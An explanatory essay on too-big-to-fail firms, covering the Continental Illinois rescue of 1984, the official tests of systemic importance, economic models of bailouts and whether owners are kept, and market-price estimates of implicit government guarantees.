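# Too-big-to-fail firms and whether states discipline owners they depend on

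## What it means for a state to depend on a firm

"Too big to fail" describes a firm whose collapse would do so much damage that people expect the government to prevent it. The phrase comes from banking, but it also fits other private companies that move payments, build warplanes, supply electricity or make the chips that artificial intelligence runs on. A state depends on a firm when it cannot let the firm's work, called its critical function, stop. Owners who know that the state needs their firm may take bigger risks, break the law or resist official demands because they expect the state not to punish them.

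Saying that a government "saved" a firm leaves out what it protected and who lost. Any assessment of a rescue or punishment therefore has to consider the critical function, the company, its shareholders, its creditors and its managers separately. The critical function, such as payments or the power supply, can continue after the company that provided it disappears. The company can survive as a legal person, with its licences and contracts, while its shareholders lose everything. Creditors, who lent the company money or left deposits with it, often lose nothing when shareholders do. Managers can lose their posts while the owners keep their stakes, or keep their posts under new owners.

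How freely a government can punish owners depends on replaceability, meaning how far the critical function can continue without the present owners or managers. Replaceability is different from size. A huge power company can run as usual the day after its shares change hands, because the plant and the engineers stay. A small firm may not survive the departure of a founder who alone understands the product. Within a single firm, shareholders who invested long ago are usually easier to replace than specialist staff.

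### What a government can do

Governments have fairly few tools, which the table lists roughly from mildest to harshest. Each entry gives the tool's usual effect, though the terms of a particular case can change it.

| Tool | Critical function | Company | Shareholders | Creditors | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee of debts | Continues | Survives | Keep their shares | Safe, as far as the guarantee reaches | Stay, unless the state sets conditions |
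| Loan | Continues while the money lasts | Survives with more debt | Keep their shares | Gain time to get out | Usually stay |
| Capital injection | Continues | Survives | Keep a smaller share of the firm | Gain a cushion against losses | Depends on the terms |
| Resolution (a legal procedure for a failing bank) | Continues, often in another bank | Closes or changes form | Lose most or all | May lose, in order of rank | Usually go |
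| Seizure | Continues under state control | Survives, under orders | Keep title, lose control | Usually keep their claims | Obey or go |
| Nationalization | Continues | Survives under state ownership | Lose their shares, with or without payment | Usually keep their claims | Stay only if the state wants them |
| Prosecution | Usually continues | Risks a fine and a conviction | Bear the fine through the share price | Rarely lose | Risk prison only if prosecutors charge them personally |
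| Debarment (a ban on government contracts) | Stops for the government, unless it makes exceptions | Loses public sales | Lose value | At risk if those sales were large | May go as the price of readmission |
| Letting the firm close | Stops, unless rivals take it over | Ends | Come last in line, usually for nothing | Divide what the assets fetch | Go |

The order is only rough because the tools affect different people. A seizure that ends after a few months can cost shareholders less than a capital injection that leaves them with a fifth of the firm. A prosecution that ends in a fine on the company takes money from shareholders but may leave the managers who broke the law in their jobs. Debarment works poorly when the government depends most on the firm, because banning its only supplier leaves it with no one to buy from.

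### Who pays when a bank loses 15

A hypothetical bank has assets of 100, funded by deposits of 60, bonds of 30 and shareholders' equity of 10. Equity is what remains for the owners after everyone else is paid, so it absorbs losses first. In this example, bondholders bear losses next and depositors last. If loans worth 15 become worthless, assets fall to 85 against debts of 90. The loss uses up all the equity and leaves 5 for someone else to bear.

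In a bail-in, the authorities make creditors absorb the losses that exceed the bank's equity. They cancel the old shares and write the bonds down from 30 to 25. Debts then equal assets, but a bank with no equity cannot safely operate, so the authorities also turn some of the remaining bonds, say 8, into new shares. The bondholders now hold bonds of 17 and shares worth 8. They have lost 5 and own the bank, and the public has paid nothing.

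With an unconditional guarantee, the state promises to pay every creditor in full, including depositors and bondholders, and asks for nothing in return. The state must therefore cover the missing 5. The shareholders' 10 is gone on paper, but they still hold the shares and choose the managers.

If the state instead nationalizes the bank without compensating shareholders and honours the bank's debts, it takes on the shortfall of 5. If it puts in 15 to bring equity back to 10, it owns a bank worth 10 and has lost 5.

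| | Shareholders lose | Bondholders lose | Depositors lose | Public loses | Owner afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail-in | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Former bondholders |
| Unconditional guarantee | 10, on paper | 0 | 0 | 5 | The old shareholders |
| Nationalization without compensation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | The state |

The guarantee and the nationalization differ only in the last column. Suppose that over the next year the assets have an even chance of rising by 15, to 100, or falling by another 15, to 70. Under the guarantee, the old shareholders collect 10 if the assets rise, and the state pays 20 if they fall. On average, the shareholders receive 5 and the state loses 10. If the state owns the bank, it collects the 10 itself when the assets rise, so its average loss is 5. Leaving the owners in place therefore transfers 5 from the public to them. It also gives them a reason to gamble, since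 a riskier bet would increase their possible gains and leave the larger losses to the state.

### Continental Illinois, 1984

The phrase "too big to fail" entered common use after the rescue of Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, based in Chicago with about $40 billion in assets. It had grown fast by lending to companies, many of them in oil and gas, and had bought $1 billion of loans from Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that failed in 1982. Illinois law kept it from opening branches, so it had few ordinary savers and borrowed on the money markets. Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* (2023) puts insured deposits at only about 15 percent of its liabilities. In May 1984, amid rumours of bankruptcy, large depositors withdrew their money electronically, and the bank lost about 30 percent of its funding in ten days.

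Officials thought the danger lay in the other banks that used Continental to hold funds and handle transactions. Almost 2,300 banks had money there, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures deposits and deals with failed banks, counted 66 with more than their entire equity at stake. According to the FDIC's *Continental Illinois and “Too Big to Fail”* (1997), congressional staff objected that this count overstated the exposure because it ignored deposit insurance and whatever Continental's assets would have fetched. The FDIC's chairman, William Isaac, answered that the small banks would still have lost more than $1 billion, with their money frozen during a long liquidation. According to Federal Reserve History, later studies of other banks' share prices found mixed and generally weak evidence that investors expected the trouble to spread. No one can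 know whether other banks would have failed, but the regulators acted on their fear of a chain of failures, and that fear determined what happened to the people with money in Continental.

On 17 May the FDIC promised that no depositor or general creditor of Continental would lose anything, whatever the legal limit on insurance. Together with a group of commercial banks, it also lent Continental $2 billion. It looked for a buyer for two months and found none. In the permanent rescue that September, the FDIC took over bad loans from the bank and put in $1 billion of new capital.

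Continental Illinois's old shareholders eventually lost all their shares. The new capital gave the FDIC a claim on 80 percent of the common stock, and the old shareholders kept the other 20 percent on the condition that, for every $20 the FDIC lost on the bad loans, it could buy one of their shares for $0.00001. According to the FDIC's description of the terms, $20 was roughly the book value of a share, $800 million of equity divided by 40 million shares, so losses of $800 million would wipe out the old owners' holding. Unlike an unconditional guarantee, this arrangement meant that the more the public lost on the loans, the less of any recovery the old owners could keep. In 1989, after losses had passed the limit, the FDIC took all the remaining shares for a total of $403, according to its case study *Continental Illinois National Bank and Trust Company*. The old shareholders did receive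 a right to buy new shares at a set price. American Action Forum's *Reconsidering Too Big to Fail* counts them among the protected, but the FDIC's figures contradict this.

The shareholders had voted for the plan. They had some leverage because the capital went in through the bank's holding company, which needed their consent. But refusing would have meant bankruptcy, as Time's *Betting Billions on a Bank* pointed out while the vote was pending. The share price had already dropped from 25¼ to 4½ dollars in under a year.

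The holding company's bondholders lost nothing, though this was rather accidental. The FDIC wanted to put its money directly into the bank, but the bond terms forbade that without the bondholders' approval. Approval was hard to get because investors all over the world held the bonds, some in bearer form with no register of owners. The FDIC therefore put the money in through the holding company, which also protected the holding company's creditors. Regulators learned from this, and when First RepublicBank of Dallas failed in 1988, the FDIC sent its money directly to the banking subsidiaries.

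The top managers and the board lost their posts only after the run. In 1982, after Penn Square failed, Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker had urged the directors to change management and lending policy. As Isaac remembered it, they replied that this would be "the end of the bank" and that the regulators would be to blame. The regulators did not force them to make the changes. But the Comptroller of the Currency, C. T. Conover, whose office supervised the bank, told Congress that the management had seemed capable and that the officers directly responsible for the Penn Square loans had already left. If Isaac's version is right, the bank's importance protected its managers only until the collapse began, because after that they could no longer threaten one.

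Replacing lower-level staff was harder. The loans that the FDIC took over had an unpaid balance of $5.2 billion, more than all the assets it was liquidating at the end of 1983, and many were in specialized fields such as energy and shipping. The FDIC lacked the staff and expertise to manage them, so it paid Continental to do it. Continental's unit for this work grew to more than 250 employees, who received bonuses for what they recovered. The rescue cost the FDIC about $1.1 billion.

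The phrase "too big to fail" came out of congressional hearings that autumn. Conover admitted that regulators had no way to handle the failure of the largest banks, and listeners took him to mean the biggest 11. According to R Street, a Washington think tank, it is still unclear why he chose that number. Congressman Stewart McKinney interrupted, "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail." The resentment was understandable, because in March and April 1984, just before the Continental rescue, the FDIC had been testing a procedure at small failed banks that made uninsured depositors share the losses. It effectively abandoned the experiment after the rescue.

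The FDIC's historians call "too big to fail" inaccurate and prefer "too big to liquidate", because large banks of the period did fail, and their shareholders lost their investments and their managers lost their jobs. That description fits Continental Illinois well, but not every rescue. In 1998 the Federal Reserve brokered a rescue of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management with $3.65 billion of private money. According to American Action Forum, the existing owners kept 10 percent, worth about $400 million, and the managers stayed on under supervision.

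Since 1991, Congress has required the FDIC to deal with failed banks in the least costly way, which often means losses for uninsured depositors. The treasury secretary can make an exception for risks to the whole system, in consultation with the president, if two-thirds of the boards of both the FDIC and the Federal Reserve support it. Later rules also require the largest banks to carry debt that can absorb losses. IFLR's *Assessing Continental’s resiliency under new loss absorption rules* applied such rules to Continental's 1984 balance sheet and arrived at $7.26 billion, enough to cover the loan losses and recapitalize a successor company. By that calculation, a bail-in could have achieved both at the expense of the bondholders, who in fact lost nothing.

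### The official tests of importance

Conover's 11 banks were an improvised list. Since 2011 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from many countries, has published a formal one, as the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) recounts. A systemically important firm is one that officials judge able to damage the wider financial system or economy by failing. The method comes from the Basel Committee, the international body that sets standards for banks. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* gives equal weight to five categories:

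- size;
- activity across borders;
- interconnectedness, meaning what a bank owes to and is owed by other financial firms, plus the securities it has issued;
- substitutability, which covers payments, assets held in custody, underwriting and trading;
- complexity.

For each indicator, the committee divides the bank's figure by the total for a large sample of banks and multiplies by 10,000, so a bank with 3 percent of the total scores 300. It then averages the five category scores. A bank goes on the list if its average reaches 130, equivalent to about 1.3 percent of the sample's activity. Supervisors can also use their judgment to add a bank that scores lower. Banks with higher scores must hold more capital. According to *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report by 第一财经, the list of 25 November 2026 has 29 banks, and JPMorgan Chase is the only one in the highest group that has any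 members.

Countries set their own tests for banks outside that system and for other financial firms. In the US, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a council of regulators, applies the test for financial firms other than banks. FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) explains that the law lets the council designate a firm if its financial distress could threaten the country's financial stability, or if the nature, scale, concentration or interconnectedness of its activities could. The Federal Reserve then sets standards for the firm. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reported in March 2026 that the council had not designated a firm for over a decade and that the last designated firms had shed the label. That month the council proposed making designation harder. It would look first at risky activities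 across whole markets, and it would designate a firm only after weighing costs against benefits and, as the law firm Orrick (2026) explains, judging how likely the firm is to get into distress.

The Basel Committee deliberately leaves that likelihood out of its score, which measures only the harm a bank's failure would do. Substitutability, the category closest to replaceability, concerns whether other banks could take over a service, not whether the same service could continue under different owners. In 2013 the committee found that this category was raising the scores of banks dominant in payments, custody and underwriting more than it had intended, and capped the category at 500. The overall score averages five categories, so substitutability can contribute at most 100, and a bank that handled every payment in the sample and did nothing else would miss the cutoff unless supervisors used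 their discretion to add it. The committee also tells supervisors to ignore the quality of a country's resolution procedures when they identify these banks, so a bank whose owners the authorities could replace over a weekend gets the same score as one whose owners they could not replace at all.

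## What formal models say about rescuing firms and removing owners

Like the official scores, the best-known economic models of rescues leave out whether anyone could replace a firm's owners. They explain why a government saves a firm, but a theory of debt shows more clearly why it keeps the owner.

### Why nobody believes a promise never to rescue

Suppose a power company's collapse would cost the country 100 and a rescue would cost 30. The government wants the owners to be careful, so it announces that it will never rescue the company. If the company fails anyway, keeping this promise costs 70 more than breaking it. The owners can work that out in advance, so they ignore the announcement.

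Suppose a firm's owners hold shares worth 50 and can run the firm in a riskier way that adds 2 a year to profits on average but brings a one-in-ten chance of collapse each year. If a rescue lets them keep their shares, they gain 2 a year and the public loses 3 on average. If they believed they would lose their shares in a collapse, they would expect to lose 5 a year for a gain of 2, and would not take the risk.

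Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that is best beforehand is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the general argument. It defines a policy as consistent if policymakers choose what is best in each period, taking as given what people have already done and assuming that later policymakers will choose in the same way. In the two-period version, people make a decision, x₁, and the government then sets its policy, π₂. A consistent government treats x₁ as fixed, even though people chose x₁ based on what they expected π₂ to be. Its calculation therefore omits the effect of π₂ on x₁, multiplied by the effect of x₁ on social welfare. Consistent policy gives the best result only if either effect is zero.

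Their example of a flood plain closely resembles a bailout. If people knew that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would not build houses. But they know the government will protect houses once they are standing, so they build them, and the army's engineers then build the levees. This happens even though the government weighs the whole future each time it decides, because it has no way to make later officials take account of how their choices affect decisions that people make earlier. Kydland and Prescott mention one remedy, a law against building on the flood plain. The equivalent for firms is to limit their risks before anything goes wrong. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists prudential regulation, the rules meant to keep banks safe, among the areas where the problem matters most, along with monetary and tax policy.

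A government could refuse one rescue to make its later promises believable. In the power company's case, refusing would cost an extra 70 immediately. If the refusal made the company's successor careful, the public would save 3 a year and take more than 23 years to recover the cost. If there were 20 such companies, all gambling until they saw the refusal, the public would save 60 a year and recover the cost in 14 months. Reputation is therefore a better reason to be strict with many small banks than with a single national power company. This fits the FDIC's behaviour in 1984, when it was strict with small banks and generous to Continental Illinois's creditors.

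### Lending more to a bad project

The Hungarian economist János Kornai described a similar problem, the soft budget constraint, in socialist economies, where firms knew that the state would cover their losses and paid little attention to profit. Most explanations were political, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment. In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) showed that the problem can arise even when the lender cares only about money.

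In their model, a bank lends 1 to an entrepreneur without knowing whether the project is good or poor. A good project finishes after one period and returns more than 1. A poor one returns nothing unless the bank lends another 1 for a second period. Suppose the finished poor project returns 1.4 to the bank. The bank would not lend 2 for that return if it knew from the start that the project was poor. But once it has made the first loan, it would lose 1 by stopping and only 0.6 by continuing, so it lends again. Entrepreneurs benefit from finishing a poor project, through perks, a better reputation or diverted money, but would lose out if the bank stopped it early. Because they expect the second loan, entrepreneurs with poor projects apply for the first.

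Dewatripont and Maskin found that splitting the lending between two banks can make the threat to stop lending believable. The first bank has only 1 to lend, so the second loan has to come from another bank. Careful supervision by the first bank raises the project's expected return, but the first bank supervises less when a second bank is involved, because the second bank cannot observe the supervision and takes part of the proceeds. If the expected return falls from 1.4 to 0.9, a second loan of 1 would lose money on average, and entrepreneurs with poor projects stop applying. Splitting the lending can also cut off slow projects that would have paid well.

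Like the single bank, a government can usually find the money for a second loan, and it may have more reason to lend because it can count jobs and public services as well as repayment. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that the contrast with divided lending is even sharper when a central lender maximizes the benefit to society instead of its own profit. The American voting rule for exceptions to least-cost resolution also divides the power to rescue, but it works by giving more people a veto and does not make a rescue less worthwhile.

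### Why banks take the same risks together

In the models so far, each firm gambles alone. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, ask why so many banks were exposed to the same danger in the financial crisis that followed the American housing boom. Before the crisis, banks had borrowed heavily for short periods to pay for long-term investments. In the model, every bank's project needs fresh money to continue in a crisis. A bank can keep cash for that purpose, or borrow as much as possible and invest everything.

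In their model, suppose a bank has 10 of its own money and faces a 30 percent chance of a crisis. Each unit it invests yields a safe 0.2 early on, and the bank can promise its lenders another 0.6 from the final return. It can invest 20 if it keeps enough cash to get through a crisis unaided, or 26.3 if it keeps none. Without help, a bank with no cash has to close its projects in a crisis, so its average scale is 70 percent of 26.3, or 18.4, which is less than the 20 it could operate at by keeping cash. But if the central bank cuts interest rates far enough in a crisis, the bank with no cash can borrow everything it needs and always operates at 26.3, so keeping cash only makes a bank smaller.

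The central bank will do this only if enough banks are in trouble. Cheap credit also funds worthless projects elsewhere in the economy, and in the model that cost is the same however many banks need help. Suppose this cost is 20 and saving each bank is worth 3 after subtracting its subsidy. Saving six banks is then worth only 18, so the central bank does nothing, but saving seven is worth 21, so it acts. A bank that gambles therefore gets help only if most of the others gamble too. When Farhi and Tirole let banks choose how closely their risks match, the banks make them as similar as they can. Standard finance theory predicts the opposite, that a firm will prefer risks that go wrong when the rest of the economy is doing well.

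Breaking up large banks would achieve nothing in this model, because smaller banks would have the same reasons to borrow short-term and take the same risks. Farhi and Tirole instead recommend a cap on short-term debt. If regulation is costly, they would apply the cap only to the institutions the authorities are most tempted to rescue. Like the law against building on the flood plain, the cap prevents the situation in which the government would give in.

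A government that puts capital into one bank can set conditions, but a central bank that cuts interest rates helps careful and reckless owners alike and cannot set conditions for either. In Farhi and Tirole's model, the government can also pay banks directly, but it wastes money on healthy banks because it cannot tell which ones are in distress. The best policy in the model always includes a rate cut and adds direct payments only when the crisis hits a large share of the banks.

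### Why the owner might stay

Nothing so far requires a government to keep the owners of a firm it rescues. The power company can keep supplying electricity whether or not its old shareholders keep their 50. Removing them would also solve much of the original problem, because owners who expect to lose 50 in a collapse will not gamble for 2 a year, even if they are certain the state will save the company. A government could therefore rescue every important firm and still have careful owners, as long as it reliably removed the owners of the firms it rescued.

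In the two banking models, the person who runs the project stays because no one else in the model can run it. Farhi and Tirole state in a footnote that they assume the manager is indispensable, so a healthy bank is no better than an ordinary investor at running a failed one. They contrast this with earlier models by Acharya and Yorulmazer, in which a healthy bank can buy a failed rival and so has a reason to avoid failing when its rival does. Dewatripont and Maskin write, also in a footnote, that the threat of jail might deter people with poor projects but may not be very credible if those people have to finish the work.

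*A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1994) explains this kind of protection. Human capital is a person's skill and knowledge, and it is inalienable because nobody can take it away and give it to someone else. In the model, an entrepreneur borrows to buy a plant and can walk out at any time. In the working paper that preceded the article, Hart and Moore (1991) assume that the worst the lender can do in response is take the plant. They also assume that the entrepreneur does not go to jail and that the lender cannot touch the entrepreneur's savings.

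Suppose the plant yields 100 with its present manager and 40 without. The 40 could come from selling the equipment or, as Hart and Moore note, from hiring someone else to run the plant, after paying that person's wages. Whoever seizes the plant can be sure of 40. The other 60 exists only if the manager keeps working, so the manager can bargain over it. If the manager could make a single final offer, the seizer would get only 40.

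In practice the seizer can probably get more. In Hart and Moore's model, the manager makes the first offer. If the seizer rejects it without liquidating the plant, each side has an equal chance of making the next offer. If that offer fails too, the plant stands idle for a period. Because both sides lose from delay, the seizer gets half the total, or what the plant yields without the manager if that is more. In the example, the seizer gets 50. A common alternative in bargaining theory gives each side what it could get alone plus half the gain from cooperating, so the seizer would get 70. The table compares the two for a plant that yields 100 with its manager, assuming the manager can earn nothing elsewhere.

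| Yield without the manager | Seizer gets, Hart and Moore | Manager gets, Hart and Moore | Seizer gets, equal split of the gain | Manager gets, equal split of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| 40 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| 90 | 90 | 10 | 95 | 5 |

In both versions, the manager does badly once a substitute is nearly as good, but the versions differ when the substitute is poor. Under an equal split, any improvement in the substitute weakens the manager, whether it comes from a trained deputy or from an AI system that can run part of the plant. In Hart and Moore's version, an improvement from 20 to 40 makes no difference, because running the plant without the manager is still worse than the bargained outcome. Hart and Moore admit that their bargaining procedure is very stylized, but suspect that other procedures would give broadly similar results.

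A manager can lose a project even when it is worth more under that manager than in liquidation. In one of their examples, a project will yield 2 in the next period and 26 in the one after, for a total of 28, while liquidating it now would yield 16. The manager cannot credibly promise the lender more than 13 of the final 26, because the manager could threaten to quit in that period and bargain the payment down to half. With the 2 from the first period, the lender can expect at most 15, which is less than the 16 from liquidation. Unless the manager has savings of at least 1 to cover the gap, the lender liquidates the project and destroys 12 of value. The same could happen to the owner of an important firm who sincerely offers to behave better but cannot make the promise binding.

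Hart and Moore's entrepreneur both owns and manages the firm. In a large listed company, the owners and managers are usually different people, and under the theory only those with the skill are protected. Ordinary shareholders have nothing the plant needs that they could threaten to withdraw. They benefit from the manager's bargaining position only if ownership and skill are linked, for instance because a founder holds the controlling shares or because engineers would resign if the state took over. Continental Illinois fits this well, since the FDIC wiped out the old shareholders but paid the loan staff to stay.

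A government can also punish managers more harshly than a lender can. It can prosecute them, fine them or take their savings, all of which Hart and Moore rule out. That should improve its bargaining position, but Dewatripont and Maskin's footnote applies while the firm still needs those managers. The government might wait and punish them once the crisis is over. Managers who foresee this will not trust an informal promise of leniency and may refuse to cooperate until they have written immunity.

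### A rule in two parts

Together, the models suggest that the state rescues a firm if a rescue costs less than a collapse. It then keeps the owner if the disruption from replacing them outweighs the benefits of discipline, which include recovering money from the owner and making other owners more careful.

In the earlier example, collapse costs 100 and rescue costs 30. If replacing the owner would lose 60 of output and the discipline is worth 20, rescuing the firm and removing the owner has a net cost of 70, so the state does better to keep the owner and pay 30. If a capable successor is ready and the disruption falls to 10, the net cost of removal falls to 20, and the state does better to remove the owner. The calculation can give different answers for the shareholders and the managers of the same firm.

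Time inconsistency affects this part of the rule too. When a firm fails, most of the benefit of discipline comes from its effect on how other owners behave later, and a government dealing with an emergency may ignore that benefit. The threat to remove an owner is still easier to believe than the threat to let the firm collapse, because removal costs only 10 when a successor is ready, while refusing the rescue costs 70. A government might well accept a cost of 10 to protect its reputation. If disruption would cost 60, though, the two threats are almost equally hard to believe.

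The state can punish an owner without removing them by taking money from them, up to the point where they would rather leave. That limit depends on the owner's outside option, which is what they would get by refusing the deal. Hart and Moore assume that the entrepreneur can earn nothing without the plant. If the manager of the plant yielding 100 could earn 35 elsewhere, the state could take no more than 65.

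The theory predicts that owners fare worse where other people can do the managers' work. The best test is to compare rescued firms of similar importance, some run by interchangeable executives and others by founders or specialists who are hard to replace. If owners in both groups fare equally well, replaceability matters less than the theory implies.

Owners should also fare worse where the law already provides a way to remove them. A government with a resolution procedure can change a bank's owners over a weekend, while one without it may have to negotiate or pass a law during the panic. Comparing a country before and after it adopts such a law would be a fair but imperfect test, because its government may already have become less patient with owners by the time the law passes.

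Owners with no outside option should get harsher terms. A bank that can raise capital privately can turn down a government's offer, and a company that can move its staff abroad can bargain over a penalty. Evidence that officials imposed the same terms on firms with and without alternatives would count against this prediction.

The number of firms in trouble should also matter. If only one bank fails, healthy rivals can buy it or supply new managers, and the government can use a tool aimed at that bank alone. Fewer buyers and managers are available when many banks fail together, and the government relies more on broad measures such as low interest rates. The owners of a firm that fails alone should therefore lose more than the owners of an equally important firm that fails in a general crisis.

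### What the models leave out

The rule treats the state as one decision-maker adding up costs for the whole country. But lobbyists press real officials to count the owners' losses more heavily than the public's. In Farhi and Tirole's model, the central bank gives weight to bankers, borrowers and workers, and they allow that these weights might stand for political influence. They also stress that a central bank should be independent of the financial industry, whereas earlier writers worried mainly about its independence from politicians. The weights are fixed, however, so owners cannot spend money to change them.

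Lobbying makes the predictions harder to test. Firms that only their present managers can run often also have large lobbying budgets, so it is hard to tell whether an owner stayed because nobody could replace them or because friends in office protected them. The firm's performance after an owner leaves offers some evidence. If it keeps operating normally, the departure probably caused less disruption than the owner had claimed it would.

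Voters' anger may lead a government to remove an owner even when the harm from the disruption outweighs the benefit of discipline, or to refuse a rescue that would have cost less than the collapse. It may also produce a visible punishment that hardly changes anyone's incentives, such as the resignation of a chief executive who was about to retire.

Courts affect how difficult and expensive it is to remove owners. A judge can order compensation, delay a takeover or give the firm back, so owners who expect to win in court have a better outside option than they do in the models. But if the courts let a government remove owners under a law it passed beforehand, its threat to do so becomes more believable.

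In the models, the government also knows more than it usually does in practice. Officials have to guess what a collapse would cost, and they often depend on the firm for information. The owners have a strong incentive to exaggerate both the damage from a collapse and the difficulty of replacing them. Continental's directors may have done so when they resisted Volcker's call for new management.

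## What market prices say about expected rescues

Lenders to a large bank, like officials, have to guess what would happen if it failed, and they can lose money if they misjudge how likely the state is to rescue it. Economists use the prices that lenders accept to measure the implicit guarantee, which is investors' belief that the state will save a firm it has made no legal promise to save.

### From the price of insurance to the chance of a rescue

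The most useful price is that of a credit default swap, a contract that works like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Leaving aside the seller's reward for bearing risk, the fee is roughly:

yearly fee = chance of insolvency × chance of no bailout × share of the debt lost

Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of becoming insolvent in a year, and its creditors would lose 60 percent of their money without a bailout. If investors think a bailout is 60 percent likely, leaving a 40 percent chance of none, the fee for insuring the bank's debt is 2 percent × 40 percent × 60 percent, or 0.48 percent of the insured amount. If they lower their estimate of a bailout to 20 percent, the fee doubles to 0.96 percent. The bank's credit spread, the extra interest it pays compared with a safe borrower, should rise in the same way because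 bondholders face the same risk. Economists quote both the fee and the spread in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so this is a rise from 48 to 96 basis points.

The fee could double because investors have lost faith in a bailout or because the chance of insolvency has risen from 2 to 4 percent. Economists therefore need a separate measure of insolvency risk, and much of their disagreement is about how to get one. They also struggle to separate the last two terms, because a 40 percent chance of losing 60 percent costs the same to insure as a 60 percent chance of losing 40 percent.

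The bank's saving from the guarantee equals the chance of insolvency times the chance of a bailout times the share lost. In the example with a 60 percent chance of a bailout, the saving is 0.72 percent a year. If the chance of insolvency falls to 0.2 percent, the saving shrinks to 0.07 percent, even though investors are as confident of a rescue as before. A small saving in calm years is therefore weak evidence that investors have stopped expecting rescues.

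### Share prices after the 1984 hearings

When the Comptroller of the Currency appeared to tell Congress in 1984 that 11 banks were too big to fail, the shareholders of those banks gained (O'Hara and Shaw 1990, cited in Acharya, Anginer and Warburton 2014, *The End of Market Discipline?*). The rescue of Continental Illinois that year protected creditors and left its old shareholders with very little. Shareholders can still profit from a guarantee that covers only creditors, because creditors who feel safe lend at lower rates, and the owners keep the saving for as long as the bank survives.

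Research on mergers supports this explanation. According to the same review, Penas and Unal (2004) found that bond spreads tended to fall after banks merged, and fell most when the combined bank held more than 2 percent of all banking assets.

### How much more cheaply large banks borrow

Acharya and colleagues studied the bonds of American financial firms that traded between 1990 and 2012. Among small and medium-sized firms, the riskier ones paid higher spreads. Risk had much less effect on the spreads of the largest firms, as one would expect if bondholders thought the state would cover their losses. After controlling for risk and other differences, they estimated that the largest firms saved an average of about 30 basis points a year on their borrowing, or about $30 billion, and more than 100 basis points in 2009.

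Large firms might borrow cheaply for reasons unrelated to bailouts, so the three economists made the same comparison among companies outside finance. Being large lowered borrowing costs substantially more for financial firms than for these companies. When the government helped rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008, spreads fell more for large financial firms than for small ones. When it let Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, go bankrupt that September, spreads rose more for the large firms. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which gave US regulators a new procedure for imposing losses on the creditors of large failing financial firms, had no significant effect on expectations of support.

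A simple comparison of large and small banks can hide the saving altogether. The International Monetary Fund (2014) found that systemically important American banks had paid higher spreads than other banks for most of the previous decade. People who think the subsidy is negligible often cite this pattern. But the important banks had also borrowed more relative to their equity. Compared only with banks that had borrowed to a similar degree, they had an advantage. A guarantee can also encourage a bank to take more risk, which raises its spread and conceals part of the benefit.

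The IMF economists preferred to use a bank's share price to calculate what insurance against its default would cost if there were no prospect of a bailout. They treated the gap between that figure and the insurance's actual cost as the value of the guarantee. Using this method and another based on credit ratings, they put the saving in 2013 at about 15 basis points or more in the United States, 25 to 60 in Japan, 20 to 60 in Britain and 60 to 90 in the euro area. They thought the euro area's figure was higher probably because its banks' finances were being repaired more slowly and its policies towards banks were different.

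The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal policy for Congress, found less consistent evidence in *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014). It ran 42 statistical models for each year from 2006 to 2013, using different measures of size, risk and how easily investors could trade the bonds. The models compared borrowing costs for banks with $1 trillion in assets and equally risky banks with $10 billion. In all 42 models, the larger banks borrowed more cheaply in 2008 and 2009. In more than half, they paid more from 2011 to 2013.

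These results conflict less than they seem to. When GAO staff assumed that risk in 2010–13 was as high as during the crisis, their estimates suggested that large banks might still have had an advantage. The formula predicts this pattern if investors still expected rescues but thought failures unlikely. GAO warned that its estimates could not separate those two beliefs. It did find direct evidence that expectations had changed. Two of the three main credit rating agencies had reduced or removed the government support they assumed for some large banks. Acharya and colleagues' finding about the Dodd-Frank Act is harder to reconcile with this change.

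### Whether creditors became less confident after 2008

Duffie (2020) reports in *Still Too Big to Fail?* that before the crisis, large banks could borrow for a year at only about 10 basis points above a nearly risk-free rate. Afterwards they had much more equity to absorb losses, but their borrowing costs never returned to that level. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) conclude in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* that creditors had become less confident of a bailout.

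The study covers Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. Its data, which the Australian National University dates to 2001–2022, include the banks' accounts and the market prices of their debt, shares and share options.

Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2019) set out the model in a presentation of an earlier version. The value of a bank's assets varies randomly, and the owners default when it falls so low that the bank is no longer worth supporting. The government may then put in enough capital to restore the bonds to full value, taking all the shares in return. Otherwise the bank goes through bankruptcy or a bail-in, and bondholders lose money. Expectations of a bailout also lead owners to default later, because they make borrowing cheaper and so make it worthwhile to keep a weak bank going.

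To control for insolvency risk, the three economists calculated each bank's distance to default. This is the gap between the value of its assets and the level at which its owners would let it default, divided by how much the value of the assets typically moves in a year. They then compared what a bank paid to borrow before and after the crisis at the same distance. They also used companies outside banking to adjust for changes in what investors charge to bear default risk in general.

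In the published paper, Berndt and colleagues found that, after controlling for insolvency risk, the banks paid spreads about 170 percent higher after the crisis on their wholesale debt, which is sold mainly to professional investors. A bank that had paid a spread of 30 basis points would pay about 81. According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), the implied chance that the government would not bail out an insolvent bank was about 5 percent before the crisis, rose to around 10 percent afterwards, and eventually reached as much as 20 percent. Under the model, a bailout is still about 87 percent likely on average.

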